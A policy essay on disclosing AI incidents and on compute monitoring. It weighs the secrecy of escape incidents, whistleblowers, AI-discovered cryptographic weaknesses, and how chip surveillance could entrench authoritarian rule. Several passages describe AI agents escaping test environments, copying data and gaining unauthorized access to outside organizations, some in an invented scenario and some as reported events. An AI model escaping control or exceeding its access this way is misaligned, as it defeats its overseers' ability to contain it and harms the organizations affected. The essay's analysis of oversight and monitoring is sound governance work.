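The most common secret in a fast response is an unrepaired weakness. If AI agents break into a company through an unknown flaw in widely used software, a full public account would show criminals and hostile states how to attack every other user. The software's maker needs time to write a fix, and its customers need time to install it. Governments also protect their sources. If an intelligence service learned of an escaped AI system by reading a rival's messages, publishing the evidence would prompt the rival to change its codes. Responders also have to keep their plans out of any channel the AI system might read.

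These secrets need to be kept for different lengths of time. A software flaw is no longer worth hiding once most users have installed the fix, which often happens within weeks. A response plan stays sensitive as long as anyone intends to use it again, and an intelligence source may stay sensitive for decades. In most cases responders can protect all of these and still disclose that an incident happened, when it happened and how much harm it did.

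### What makes a slow trend visible

An agency that wants to know whether AI systems are escaping control more often needs complete records, including embarrassing incidents. Its definitions have to stay the same, because if it stopped counting escapes that did no damage, the total could fall while the danger grew. Outsiders need the data too, since the agency may prefer a reassuring answer or make mistakes. Employees who see something go wrong must be able to report it without losing their jobs.

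In the following illustration, incidents double from 20 to 40 a year while the share officials make public falls from 80 to 40 percent.

| Illustration | All incidents | Share made public | Public count | Kept secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 20 | 80% | 16 | 4 |
| Year 2 | 25 | 64% | 16 | 9 |
| Year 3 | 30 | 53% | 16 | 14 |
| Year 4 | 35 | 46% | 16 | 19 |
| Year 5 | 40 | 40% | 16 | 24 |

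Incidents have doubled, but the share made public has halved, so public reports show 16 incidents every year. Anyone who relies on those reports concludes that nothing has changed.

This can happen without any intent to deceive. Suppose officials publish every minor incident and keep every serious one secret. If there are 16 minor incidents each year and serious ones increase sixfold, from 4 to 24, the same policy produces exactly these figures in both years.

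Journalists can fill only part of the gap. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs an incident monitor that draws on press articles, so it misses incidents that reporters never hear about. One entry, OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), covers OpenAI's decision to dissolve the team that watched for catastrophic risks. The monitor lists it because the change could plausibly make future harm more likely. Tracking such changes is reasonable, but a total that combines company reorganizations with break-ins would be hard to interpret as a trend.

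### One incident on two timetables

In an invented incident, AI agents leave a laboratory's test environment through an unknown flaw in cloud software and copy files from a hospital group. The table covers the first 72 hours and then the following year.

| Illustration | Who should know what | How secrecy can become permanent |
|---|---|---|
| **Hour 1:** a monitor raises an alarm | The laboratory's response team sees everything | Staff treat the incident as an internal matter and keep no record |
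| **Hours 1 to 12:** the team stops the agents and traces their route | The hospital group and the cloud company learn which systems the agents entered, and how | Lawyers discourage staff from putting anything in writing |
| **Hours 12 to 24:** the laboratory alerts others at risk | The government's emergency office gets a full technical account. Other laboratories, and foreign governments through any incident channel, get the warning signs | Officials classify the whole account, including harmless facts |
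| **Hours 24 to 72:** the government informs the public | Everyone learns that the incident happened, whose data the agents copied and what to do. The flaw stays secret | The announcement promises details later but gives no date |
| **Weeks 2 to 6:** the cloud company issues a repair | Customers learn that it is urgent. Once most have installed it, everyone can learn what the flaw was | Nobody has the job of checking whether the reason for secrecy has ended |
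| **Months 2 and 3:** outside investigators study the incident | The investigators see all the logs, the automatic records of what the agents did | The laboratory chooses which logs to hand over |
| **Month 6:** the investigators report | The public learns the cause, the harm and how long detection took | A lawsuit or an official inquiry gives the laboratory a reason to say less |
| **Month 12:** the incident enters a national register | Anyone can compare it with earlier incidents, and researchers can study edited logs | The remaining secrets have no expiry date |

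Secrecy is most likely to become permanent in the weeks after the repair. During the emergency, many people argue about what to release. A month later, the flaw is harmless and the response team has moved on, but the embarrassment and legal risk remain, so the people who could release the information have the least reason to do so. Responders could guard against this by setting an end date for each secret on the first day and requiring a reason for any extension.

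The escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 departed from this timetable at both its start and its end. According to an August letter from Representative Casar's office (2026), the company failed to detect the escape for several days, so the first 72 hours had probably passed before anyone responded. OpenAI then disclosed a good deal through a blog post, a technical presentation at a security conference and information provided to two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published a detailed report in late August.

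But the company did not release the logs, and Representative Casar's office called the company's August 31 reply insufficient. In September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) pointed to reporting that OpenAI may have limited the independent audit and that the operation was broader than the company had acknowledged. Some of the logs may well describe weaknesses that attackers could still use, but without the logs, outsiders can't check how the incident unfolded or compare it closely with the next one.

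The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI Act, also found that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient, according to a report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The office sent information requests to OpenAI and to Anthropic, one of whose models had gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. The requests covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models.

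As of December 6, the Commission was still assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Formal proceedings could open in December or be delayed until January. A company that broke the rules could be fined €15 million or 3 percent of its global annual turnover, whichever is higher (Faisal, 2026, *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*). Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). If it does not, European officials could lack the power to demand records of escapes during testing, which are among the best early evidence about a fast takeover.

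A legal power to demand records prevents a company from choosing what the regulator sees. However, the records go to the Commission, not the public, and a company that expects its disclosures to lead to a fine has a reason to volunteer less next time.

### Employees who report bad news

Investigators and regulators often depend on employees to tell them where to look. Suppose five employees know about each incident, and each independently has a 30 percent chance of reporting it to someone outside the company. Outsiders then hear about 83 percent of incidents on average. If fear lowers each employee's chance to 10 percent, they hear about only 41 percent. That is about the same drop as in the incident table, and it can happen without an official decision to keep anything secret.

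In October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that all three had been involved in the Hugging Face investigation. OpenAI said an investigation found they had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", which it called a breach of trust. It denied that the firings were related to safety concerns or speaking out.

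The researchers dispute this. Chan (2026) reports in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that Korbak was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI itself had brought in to investigate. Korbak replied that talking to METR was part of the job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring and, according to the researchers' letter, had removed sensitive details before sharing any material. Balesni believes the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The researchers also write in the letter that they fear the company's messages about the dismissals have discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety.

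Outsiders have little basis for choosing between these accounts. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers, WSJ Reports* (2026) notes that OpenAI's first statement did not disclose what information the three had shared. A company investigating a break-in needs rules about who may share details of unrepaired weaknesses. But whichever side is right, an employee at another laboratory who followed the case could reasonably conclude that talking to an outside investigator is risky. Nobody has measured how many people now keep quiet for this reason.

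### A secret that may last for years

The most difficult recent case involves discoveries that nobody is known to have exploited. On December 2, 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA) and two other American agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of "some cryptography currently in use". The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The same day, the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, encryption that should also withstand future quantum computers.

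Three days later, in a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) confirmed that researchers at both companies had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies had reported them to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods or exactly when they found the weaknesses. Both plan to move their own systems to the new encryption by mid-2027. As of December 6, neither they nor the government had named the affected algorithms, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026).

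There is a strong case for withholding the methods. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, so users can't patch them and have to replace the encryption itself, which takes years. A presidential order from June gives American agencies until 2035 to finish, with earlier deadlines for the most important systems (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The NSA also warns that adversaries are collecting encrypted messages now to read later, so a method for breaking the old encryption would stay valuable even after everyone had stopped using that encryption. Emergency secrecy could easily last into the late 2030s.

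Partial secrecy has had drawbacks, however. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) describes how experts tried to guess what was wrong. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely respected cryptography library, looked at which algorithms the NSA had told operators to remove and inferred that the discovery might be a way for ordinary computers to attack 256-bit elliptic curves, a very common form of encryption. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, advised people to assume that both elliptic curves and RSA, the other main method on the web, were affected. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought people were reading too much into the warning. Soghoian worries that organizations will break important systems by rushing the switch.

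Valsorda's guess may be wrong, but the reasoning shows why it is hard to warn people without revealing the secret behind the warning. Officials can't tell people which encryption methods to replace first without hinting at which ones are weak. Vaguer advice protects the secret better, but it doesn't help a hospital decide whether to spend its budget on encryption this year or next.

Withholding the dates of discovery is harder to defend than withholding the methods. The dates would show outsiders how quickly AI is getting better at breaking codes, and how long the companies and the government waited before warning anyone. But they might also help a rival work out which model made the discovery and how capable its own model would have to be to repeat it. That reason for secrecy will weaken as newer models appear, so the dates could become public long before the methods do.

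An agency that breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones may also have its own reasons for delay. The US government has a process for deciding whether to disclose security flaws it finds. Soghoian argues that this process favors secrecy and probably doesn't cover attacks on the mathematics of encryption. He also says the NSA may have already known of the weaknesses and kept them secret to use them, but acknowledges that only people with access to classified information could tell.

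### When a promise of secrecy brings in more evidence

Secrecy can also help a monitoring body learn more. A government that catches a rival breaking an agreement often wants to reveal it, but disclosing the evidence may expose a spy or an intercepted channel. Carnegie and Carson (2019), in *The Disclosure Dilemma*, argue that an international organization can ease this problem if it can analyze and act on sensitive information without spreading it widely. They collected data on intelligence disclosures and examined all known cases of nuclear proliferation. After the IAEA got better at protecting intelligence, member states shared more of it, and the number of undeclared nuclear facilities fell.

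The increase in sharing is good evidence for the argument, though it comes from a single agency. The fall in undeclared facilities is weaker evidence, because the IAEA's inspectors also gained more power to investigate them. Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, likewise considers shared intelligence critical to verification but warns that sharing it creates risks for both the intelligence services and the international body. A government might lose a source, and the body might lose its reputation for neutrality if people thought it worked for one country's intelligence service.

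A comparable body for AI could be very useful in a fast takeover or a conflict between AI powers. If one government learned that a rival's AI system had escaped, it could pass the evidence to the rival through the body without publishing it. If the rival trusted the body, it would be more likely to believe a warning from the body than from an adversary.

The same body would be a poor source for public monitoring. States choose what to share, and they will usually be more willing to report on rivals than on themselves or their allies. Carnegie and Carson found that sharing intelligence gives states subtle leverage over the organization that receives it. A rise in reported violations by one country might therefore only mean that another country's spies had become interested in it.

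The body might also have its own reasons to keep the totals secret. In an earlier article, *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, Carnegie and Carson argue that revealing violations can weaken international rules, because it raises the known rate of cheating and makes each violation look more threatening to other states. Enforcers who understand this publicize violations selectively. Selective publicity may help hold an agreement together, but it would make the published totals unreliable.

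Much of the evidence for a gradual loss of control doesn't need to be secret. Ordinary statistical offices can find out, without secret sources, how many welfare decisions a government leaves to AI or how much of the national income goes to workers, and publish the figures on fixed dates. Keeping this work separate from the body that handles intelligence would stop that body's secrecy from spreading to it. The two kinds of work overlap mostly in incident records, which both emergency responders and critics concerned with long-run trends need.

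### Compromises and what they lose

Delayed publication works well when information only needs to stay secret briefly or the danger is remote. In November 2026 Anthropic showed a separate set of results, on the newer lattice-based encryption, to outside cryptographers and the US government before publishing them. The attack was theoretical and would have needed a quantum computer that doesn't exist, so letting everyone examine it soon afterward did little harm.

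Delaying the publication of serious incidents can distort the trend. Suppose that officials in the earlier illustration publish minor incidents at once and serious ones after two years. At the end of year 5, the public record shows 20, 25, 30, 16 and 16 incidents. The count seems to have fallen by almost half, although the real number has reached 40. Even a uniform delay matters if events move quickly. If incidents double every year, the public sees 71 percent of the current rate with a six-month delay and only 25 percent with a two-year delay.

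Officials could correct the false decline by immediately publishing how many incidents they are withholding. Adding the 24 secret incidents to the 16 public ones would give the true total of 40. These counts take little effort to produce and reveal little about any one event. But readers can't check them or tell whether officials categorized the incidents correctly. Counts can also reveal more than intended when few companies report. If only two laboratories contribute to a total, each can subtract its own incidents to learn the other's count. Combining several months or countries would hide each laboratory's count better, but make the trend less precise.

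Tiered access lets some outsiders check the full records while the public sees a summary. After the American warning about encryption, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). His agency had learned of it through classified channels. This gave the public a second expert opinion, though from a close American ally. Whitehouse referred questions about the continuing secrecy to the NSA.

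Whoever grants tiered access can also take it away. Soghoian understands that the experts who know about the encryption discovery have promised secrecy and could lose access to further information if they spoke out. METR could study the Hugging Face incident because OpenAI had invited it. Investigators would be more independent if a regulator or court chose them and the company could not remove them. But they still could not show the public the evidence for an unwelcome conclusion, and a rival government would have little reason to trust investigators its opponent had approved.

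Protected reporting helps when official records leave something out. In a 2024 letter printed in VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety*, current and former employees of AI companies asked for a way to raise concerns anonymously with boards, regulators and an independent organization. A law could create such a channel and forbid companies from punishing people who use it in good faith. In a dispute like the one at OpenAI, an official authorized to see the information could then judge whether sharing it had been dangerous.

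Such a law protects the employee, but the report may still end up in a confidential file. In a small team, managers can often guess who wrote the report. Employees can also report only what they can see. Someone at a laboratory may notice that an agent has escaped, but no single employee can see that ministries across a country are gradually leaving their decisions to AI.

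## How monitoring of computing power can become surveillance

Governments that can't rely on companies and their employees to report dangerous work can instead use compute monitoring, which means tracking where AI chips are, who uses them and what kind of work the chips do. The mildest form resembles an aircraft register. But each form leaves a gap that a more intrusive one would close, and officials who tried to close every gap would end up reading private data and questioning scientists about their ideas.

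### The monitoring ladder

| Step | What the monitor collects | What this detects | What else it can reveal | Who is affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Serial numbers, owners and sites | Missing chips, large undeclared purchases | A firm's investment plans and its strength relative to rivals | Chipmakers, cloud companies, large laboratories |
| Location check | Each chip's approximate position | Smuggling | When a firm moves or resells equipment | Owners of exported chips |
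| Customer identification | Names, funding and ultimate owners of buyers and renters | Front companies, banned users | Unannounced projects, investors, business ties | Anyone who rents many chips, including start-ups and universities |
| Workload classification | Hours of chip use, network traffic, type of job | Undeclared training runs | When a product is due, how many people use it and at what times | Cloud customers and, indirectly, their users |
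| Inspection of code and data | Programs, training data, questions and answers | Forbidden methods and uses | Trade secrets, and what users asked about their health, business or politics | Everyone whose data passes through the site |
| Limits on research | Interviews, papers, researchers' contacts | Work on forbidden methods | Opinions, friendships, career plans | Researchers, students and the people they talk to |

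MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would prohibit groups of more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored sites. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would not affect households, but it could affect a university department or a small company. To find chips already sold, governments would combine sales records, compulsory declarations, data on power use, intelligence and whistleblower reports.

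A register can be out of date or false. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, describes a smuggler who set up a shell company in Malaysia and ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller. The smuggler installed them in a local data center to fool inspectors, then shipped them to China. A location check would have shown that the chips had left Malaysia. Such a check can establish roughly which country a chip is in without revealing its exact position or what it is computing.

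Checking a chip's location doesn't show who is using it. The White House's 2025 AI Action Plan endorsed location checks, but *Five Interesting Things about the White House AI Action Plan* points out that a company could still legally install a large cluster in Malaysia and rent it to anyone. To find out who is using the chips, officials need the names of the company's customers.

The United States already asks for checks on buyers in some chip sales to China. The Council on Foreign Relations explains that under a 2026 rule, exporters must certify that their Chinese buyers run "robust" checks on their own customers, will not pass on model weights and will not give restricted parties remote access. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai describes American guidance that asks customers to show a business record from before October 2022, the source of their funds and their ultimate owners.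 An honest company founded in 2024 could not produce such a record, and may have more trouble with these checks than a dishonest buyer would. IAPS's *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, a think tank's assessment of the 2026 rule, finds that the government has almost no leverage to enforce a buyer's security plan once the chips have left the country.

If officials can't trust what customers say about themselves, they can look at how those customers use computing power. Cloud companies already know how many chips a customer uses, of what type and at what hours, and how much internet traffic passes through them. Heim and colleagues explain that these records help distinguish training from the use of a finished model, because a model that serves users needs constant internet traffic, while training usually draws on data stored on site.

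Chips could report much more, including the amount of compute and data used for a model, its training techniques and its deployments, according to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025). *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper on MIRI's website, describes a system that would capture evidence identifying every run of a model, with the chip and the time. Inspectors would need some of this information to enforce MIRI's draft treaty, which would ban training above 10<sup>24</sup> operations and require approval and monitoring above 10<sup>22</sup>. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, took about four times the upper limit.

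Records of computing use can reveal a large training run without showing whether it will produce a weather model or a forbidden one. Inspecting the code and data would show which, but these contain trade secrets and, at a site that serves the public, the text users entered. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* acknowledges this problem and proposes that the verifier normally receive only digital fingerprints of the evidence.

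In the most intrusive form of monitoring, governments track ideas as well as computers. MIRI's draft treaty would ban research that brings superintelligence closer or undermines verification, with exceptions for applications such as self-driving cars. Governments would check compliance through intelligence work, interviews with researchers and whistleblower programs. MIRI thinks only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, so the ban would affect far fewer people than monitoring every computer. But it would be much more personal, because an interviewer can hardly find out what scientists are working on without also learning whom they talk to and what they believe.

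### Why inspectors ask to see more

Suppose data centers run 100,000 lawful large jobs and 10 illicit ones in a year. An automated monitor flags 9 of the illicit jobs but also flags 1 percent of the lawful ones. Inspectors then receive 1,009 flags, of which 9 are genuine.

| Illustration | Lawful jobs flagged | Illicit jobs flagged | Share of flags that are genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 1,000 | 9 | 0.9% |
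| The agency makes the monitor more sensitive | 5,000 | 10 | 0.2% |
| The agency collects more data about every job | 100 | 9 | 8.3% |

Because fewer than one flag in a hundred is genuine, inspectors can't punish anyone based on a flag alone. They have to look inside the flagged jobs, which means opening the code or data of 1,000 lawful jobs to find nine illicit ones. Cost would not prevent this, because if each inspection took two working days, nine or ten inspectors could check all the flags in a year.

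One illicit job would still escape. If it did serious harm, the public would ask why nobody had inspected it. Opening so many lawful jobs would draw few complaints, because the customers might never find out. An agency that wanted to avoid blame could therefore make its monitor more sensitive. In the table, this catches the tenth illicit job but makes inspectors open five times as many lawful ones.

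If the agency collected more about every job, such as the customer's identity and the type of program, and this cut false flags to 0.1 percent, inspectors would open only 109 jobs. Far fewer customers would face a full inspection, but the agency would hold a more detailed file on each of the 100,010 jobs. A government therefore can't minimize both kinds of intrusion and needs to decide which it considers worse.

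This pressure has had some effect on American export policy. The Biden administration's "diffusion rule" capped the number of advanced chips that companies could export to most countries (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). After the Trump administration dropped the rule in 2025, former officials suggested cutting the largest order that needs no license from 1,700 H100-class chips to perhaps 500, according to the law firm Steptoe, which would let the government see more shipments. But the repeal is evidence that governments can also loosen controls, at least when the chip industry and foreign customers want them to.

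### Cheaper training and home computers

Even an agency that monitored large data centers well enough would have to monitor smaller ones over time, because better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given capability. MIRI's draft treaty uses an estimate that the compute needed falls to a third each year. Joe Carlsmith (2026), who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, cites the same research for an estimate that it halves every eight months, with a range of five to fourteen months.

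Suppose that training a dangerous model takes 10,000 chips today. If the requirement halves every eight months, 16 chips will be enough in about six years. With the shortest and longest halving times in the range, it would take four years or eleven. A halt to advanced development might slow this progress, since researchers need compute for their experiments, but automated research could speed it up. A single discovery can also lower the requirement faster than the trend predicts. MIRI cites an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven, or roughly two years of ordinary progress.

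MIRI warns that if algorithms kept improving, ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. It doubts that anyone could monitor them and considers it morally undesirable to try. This is one reason it wants to restrict research, because governments could leave laptops alone if algorithms stopped improving. On this view, if governments didn't monitor some thousands of researchers, they would eventually have to monitor everyone.

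Consumer hardware is already somewhat useful for training. IAPS's *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?* estimates that data center chips trained large models only about three times as fast as consumer graphics chips in 2025, though the gap should grow to five times by 2035. Someone who stockpiled consumer chips could quickly replicate GPT-4 but could not keep up with the leading models. CNAS notes that the United States began requiring permission to export certain consumer graphics chips in October 2023, a year after its first broad controls on AI chips.

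The plan in *AI 2040: Plan A* is meant to finish before home computers become a problem. The forecasters of the AI Futures Project published this scenario in July 2026 to describe what they think governments should do. In it, the United States and China locate an estimated 98.5 percent of AI chips and move them to "whitesites", licensed data centers that the other side's auditors may inspect. The two governments then raise the permitted level of AI together and delay superintelligence until 2040. *Introducing Plan A*, on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, gives cheaper training as one reason for this time limit. Once academic hardware can train a dangerous AI, neither government can be sure that the other is complying, and preventing such training entirely "could require authoritarian-seeming interventions".

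Alexander sets out the plan's thresholds for consumer hardware in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026). Training one leading model would take 5 to 10 percent of all the phones and computers in the world, linked together. The largest successful training run across separate sites has reached only about 0.1 percent of the scale of leading runs, and it used AI chips. A secret project on home computers is therefore implausible today.

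At current growth rates, consumer hardware production would reach about twice its current level in the mid-2030s, though an AI-driven economic boom could bring that forward. If production were on course to reach that level, governments could either cap it through tradable permits or make manufacturers redesign consumer chips so that the chips could not train AI. Either way, buyers might pay more, but they would not need a license.

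Redesigning laptop chips so that they can't train AI could protect privacy better than monitoring, because nobody would need to watch how the laptops are used. Owners would still have to trust the chip's design. CNAS contrasts Apple's Secure Enclave, which blocks unauthorized software while protecting the owner's data, with the NSA's Clipper chip, which had a built-in back door for government officials.

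### Could control of compute entrench authoritarian rule?

*Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe* makes the strongest case against strict control. Its author played a leading role in advising the US government on chip export controls. The essay argues that the means of slowing AI carry their own risks, which people often leave out when they weigh the risk of extinction against a delay in AI's benefits. Whoever ran a strict regime over the world's compute would hold great power, because the controls would have to be severe and chips are so important. A government could use that power against its own citizens as well as its rivals. With many democracies weakening, political leaders might use it to make their rule permanent. The resulting society could contain so much suffering and so little liberty that it would be worse than no future at all.

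The author rejects the comparison that supporters of control often make between AI chips and uranium. Large quantities of uranium have two main uses, bombs and electricity, and inspectors don't need to monitor electricity users to make sure that a power station does not divert its fuel. But AI chips are themselves useful for almost everything, so inspectors have to look at what users are doing to prevent dangerous uses. The author spent months looking for a technical method that would identify only the excessively risky uses and protect everyone else's privacy, and concluded that probably none exists. This is expert testimony, but a failed search does not prove that there is no such method. The author also accepts some export controls and customer checks, so the objection is mainly to the upper steps of the ladder.

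Alexander replies that Plan A regulates an industry and leaves most people alone. Chip factories, large buyers and data centers would register and admit inspectors, much as American factories and pharmacies do for controlled medicines such as Xanax. Those rules annoy doctors and patients and sometimes cause shortages, but they have not produced a police state. Chip factories should be easier to regulate, because there are fewer of them and larger companies own them. Alexander expects the rules to move the chip industry from about the 50th to the 95th percentile of American industries for regulatory burden. He wrote parts of the plan, though less of it than of the group's previous scenario, so he is not an independent judge of it.

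The comparison with medicines has a weakness, because drug rules extend from factories to records on individual patients. Alexander explains that pharmacies enter each sale into a database that every doctor in the state can read. Critics of chip regulation fear that it will expand in the same way.

Alexander also argues that the United States has already adopted much of such a regime with little protest, and cites the 2026 rules on customer checks, model weights and physical security. But those rules apply to chips for China, whereas Plan A would cover American data centers too. A better comparison is the monitoring of chatbot conversations. Before a mass shooting in Canada in February 2026, about a dozen OpenAI employees debated whether to report the killer's conversations to the police. Plan A would reduce this kind of monitoring because it calls for "zero data retention" in consumer AI,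 so companies would not store what people ask.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique from July 2026, argues that this promise is weak. Under Plan A, governments would have physical access to nearly all AI use in readable form, through taps on the optical cables. The plan would limit zero retention to the equivalent of 100,000 H100 chips worldwide. Another 100 million could run with a partial guarantee and 100 billion with none, so only about one chip in a million would offer full privacy. The plan also details how each government could punish the other for leaving the deal, but it gives neither a way to enforce privacy for citizens. One of the plan's authors replied that it would still work with a much larger private share, and that surveillance would be worse under most of the alternatives. If so, negotiators could raise the limit. The lack of enforcement is a more serious problem,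 because both governments might prefer a version without the privacy rules.

The two sides disagree about what happens without strict controls. Alexander expects the race to leave one company, or the government that takes it over, with overwhelming power. MIRI warns that between one and ten people might control the first superintelligence. Plan A is supposed to prevent this by spreading the technology. It would require companies to publish their research methods, and it predicts that by 2035 about ten companies, in three to six countries, would each have at least a quarter of the leader's compute. *Draconian measures* gives no comparable forecast. It treats the dangers of uncontrolled AI as uncertain and concludes that society has to muddle through.

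They also differ on how closely governments will follow the plan. Alexander concedes that a less idealistic government could adopt the parts that concentrate power, such as the ban on training new models with downloadable weights, and drop the requirement to publish methods. If that is likely, the plan should be judged by the version governments would carry out.

Finally, they may disagree about how bad permanent dictatorship would be. Suppose strict controls cut the risk of an AI catastrophe from 10 to 4 percent. If dictatorship is as bad as that catastrophe, the controls are worthwhile only if they raise the probability of dictatorship by less than 6 percentage points. If it is twice as bad, the limit is 3 points. But if an uncontrolled race is likely to end in dictatorship, the controls could reduce both risks. The disagreement about where an uncontrolled race would lead therefore matters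 most, and it is also the hardest to settle in advance with evidence.

Controls on the supply of chips might reduce the need for surveillance. CNAS argued in 2024 that without export controls, preventing malicious uses of AI could require an intrusive surveillance regime. A country that keeps chips away from dangerous buyers has less reason to inspect everyone's work. This approach works best while few chips are in circulation and training is expensive.

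### How joint restraint centralizes power

Carlsmith takes both dangers seriously. A company that slows down alone, for example by using its lead over competitors to do safety work, gives nobody power over the others, but restraint by many parties at once requires someone to check and enforce it.

Carlsmith thinks a national regulator could oversee AI development without controlling AI itself. The US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft but doesn't build them, and several manufacturers can compete under its rules. An AI regulator could likewise review a company's evidence that its next model is safe, keep the company's secrets, and approve or refuse the project.

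Rival states have no such neutral party. An international body that judged an American project would need to see the project's most sensitive methods, and the United States would expect Chinese staff or spies to leak them. China would have the same fear about its own projects. The states could avoid the problem by sharing all their methods, perhaps in one joint project, or one dominant power could impose restraint on everyone else. But the leading country would lose its advantage by sharing, and a single project or a dominant power would leave very few people in control of the most capable AI. A body that could only block projects would need to know less, but it could not approve safe ones, and states might be less willing to join.

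Restrictions on algorithms raise the greatest concern about surveillance, because satellites can't detect research. Carlsmith notes that the Soviet Union ran a huge biological weapons program for years in violation of a treaty that had no effective verification. He writes that monitoring strong enough to rule out secret AI research, even within a single country, would be "extremely scary in itself", and much scarier than monitoring chips. But without it, if the leading developer paused, a rogue developer with a tenth as much compute could catch up in a little over two years at recent rates of progress.

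Carlsmith still favors building the option to restrain AI. If some realistic paths lead to extinction unless developers slow down, a society that can't slow down can't avoid extinction on those paths. Controls on compute alone could probably remain effective for at least a few years, which would be the most valuable years for safety research. By Carlsmith's rough figures for other risks, a year's delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk from AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. But that calculation assumes ideal restraint with no harmful side effects, so it doesn't include the danger of dictatorship.

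A credible means of joint restraint could lead rival countries to hold back from rushing to build superintelligence. In one of Carlsmith's examples, the risk of extinction is 50 percent if a country builds superintelligence first, 60 percent if its rival does, and 10 percent if neither rushes. With those risks, a country that expects its rival to rush has reason to rush too, but one that expects restraint may well prefer to hold back.

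To limit abuse, Carlsmith suggests dividing oversight among independent bodies, giving powers an expiry date and requiring transparency. Carlsmith remains most worried about plans that rely on the military dominance of one country or coalition, even a democratic one, and accepts that restraint could do more harm than good in practice. To have the option of restraint, governments would also have to set up registers and inspectorates before they knew whether they would need them.

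### The safeguards of 2024

*Computing Power and the Governance of AI* (2024) anticipated much of this argument. It warned that compute governance could violate civil liberties and entrench authoritarian regimes, and proposed five safeguards. Several of its nineteen authors worked at OpenAI, and it acknowledged that readers might suspect a bias toward developers.

| Safeguard proposed in 2024 | Adoption by early December 2026 |
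|---|---|
| Leave out small-scale computing and computing unrelated to AI | Mostly adopted: rules aim at large models and data center chips, though export controls have reached some consumer chips |
| Use methods that protect privacy | Partly adopted: location checks can avoid revealing what a chip does, but Congress has not yet passed the bill that would require them |
| Control activities in advance only where later penalties would not be enough | Partly adopted: export controls target security risks but cover harmless buyers too |
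| Review the rules regularly | Governments have changed the rules often, but mostly through political reversals |
| Limit officials' powers and let people challenge them | Least adopted: the bills that would give AI companies hearings or appeals have not passed |

*To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) recorded the size thresholds as they stood in March 2024. An American executive order required reports on models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, which no model had yet reached. The EU's AI Act set its threshold at 10<sup>25</sup>, which then covered three or four systems. The European threshold became law, but President Trump revoked the American order in January 2025. A fixed threshold covers more systems each year as training runs grow, so it needs regular review to stay focused on the largest.

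The 2024 report recommended customer checks only for direct buyers of large amounts of cloud computing, which would hardly affect consumers. The 2026 rule for China goes further by requiring exporters to vouch for how buyers check their own customers.

The procedural safeguards included public consultation on new rules, protection for whistleblowers, internal inspectors, court review and public reports. The June 2026 order against Anthropic came without public consultation, and the company had no hearing beforehand under the export controls on which the order was based. Monitoring by intelligence agencies would be even harder to challenge. The Institute for Progress (IFP) recommends that American intelligence agencies develop their own means of monitoring compute. This could help detect foreign projects that inspectors may not visit, but the public would learn little about how the agencies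 used it. Governments have thus done more to limit which computers they monitor than what officials may do with the results.

### The people who would notice a gradual loss

If officials can see what runs on the computers everyone depends on, they weaken the journalists, opposition parties, trade unions and independent scientists who might notice and resist a gradual loss of control. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that people will use advanced AI to run businesses, design products and plan election campaigns. A government with access to that work could learn an opponent's strategy before the campaign began.

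In a hypothetical example, a newspaper suspects that ministers no longer read the AI-written advice they approve. Its reporters need AI to compare thousands of decisions with the advice behind them. The monitoring agency can see that the newspaper has rented a large amount of compute and, if it also inspects the data being processed, which decisions the reporters are examining. Agency officials warn the ministry, which tidies its records before the story is published. Even without censorship, future sources may decide that talking to the newspaper is too risky.

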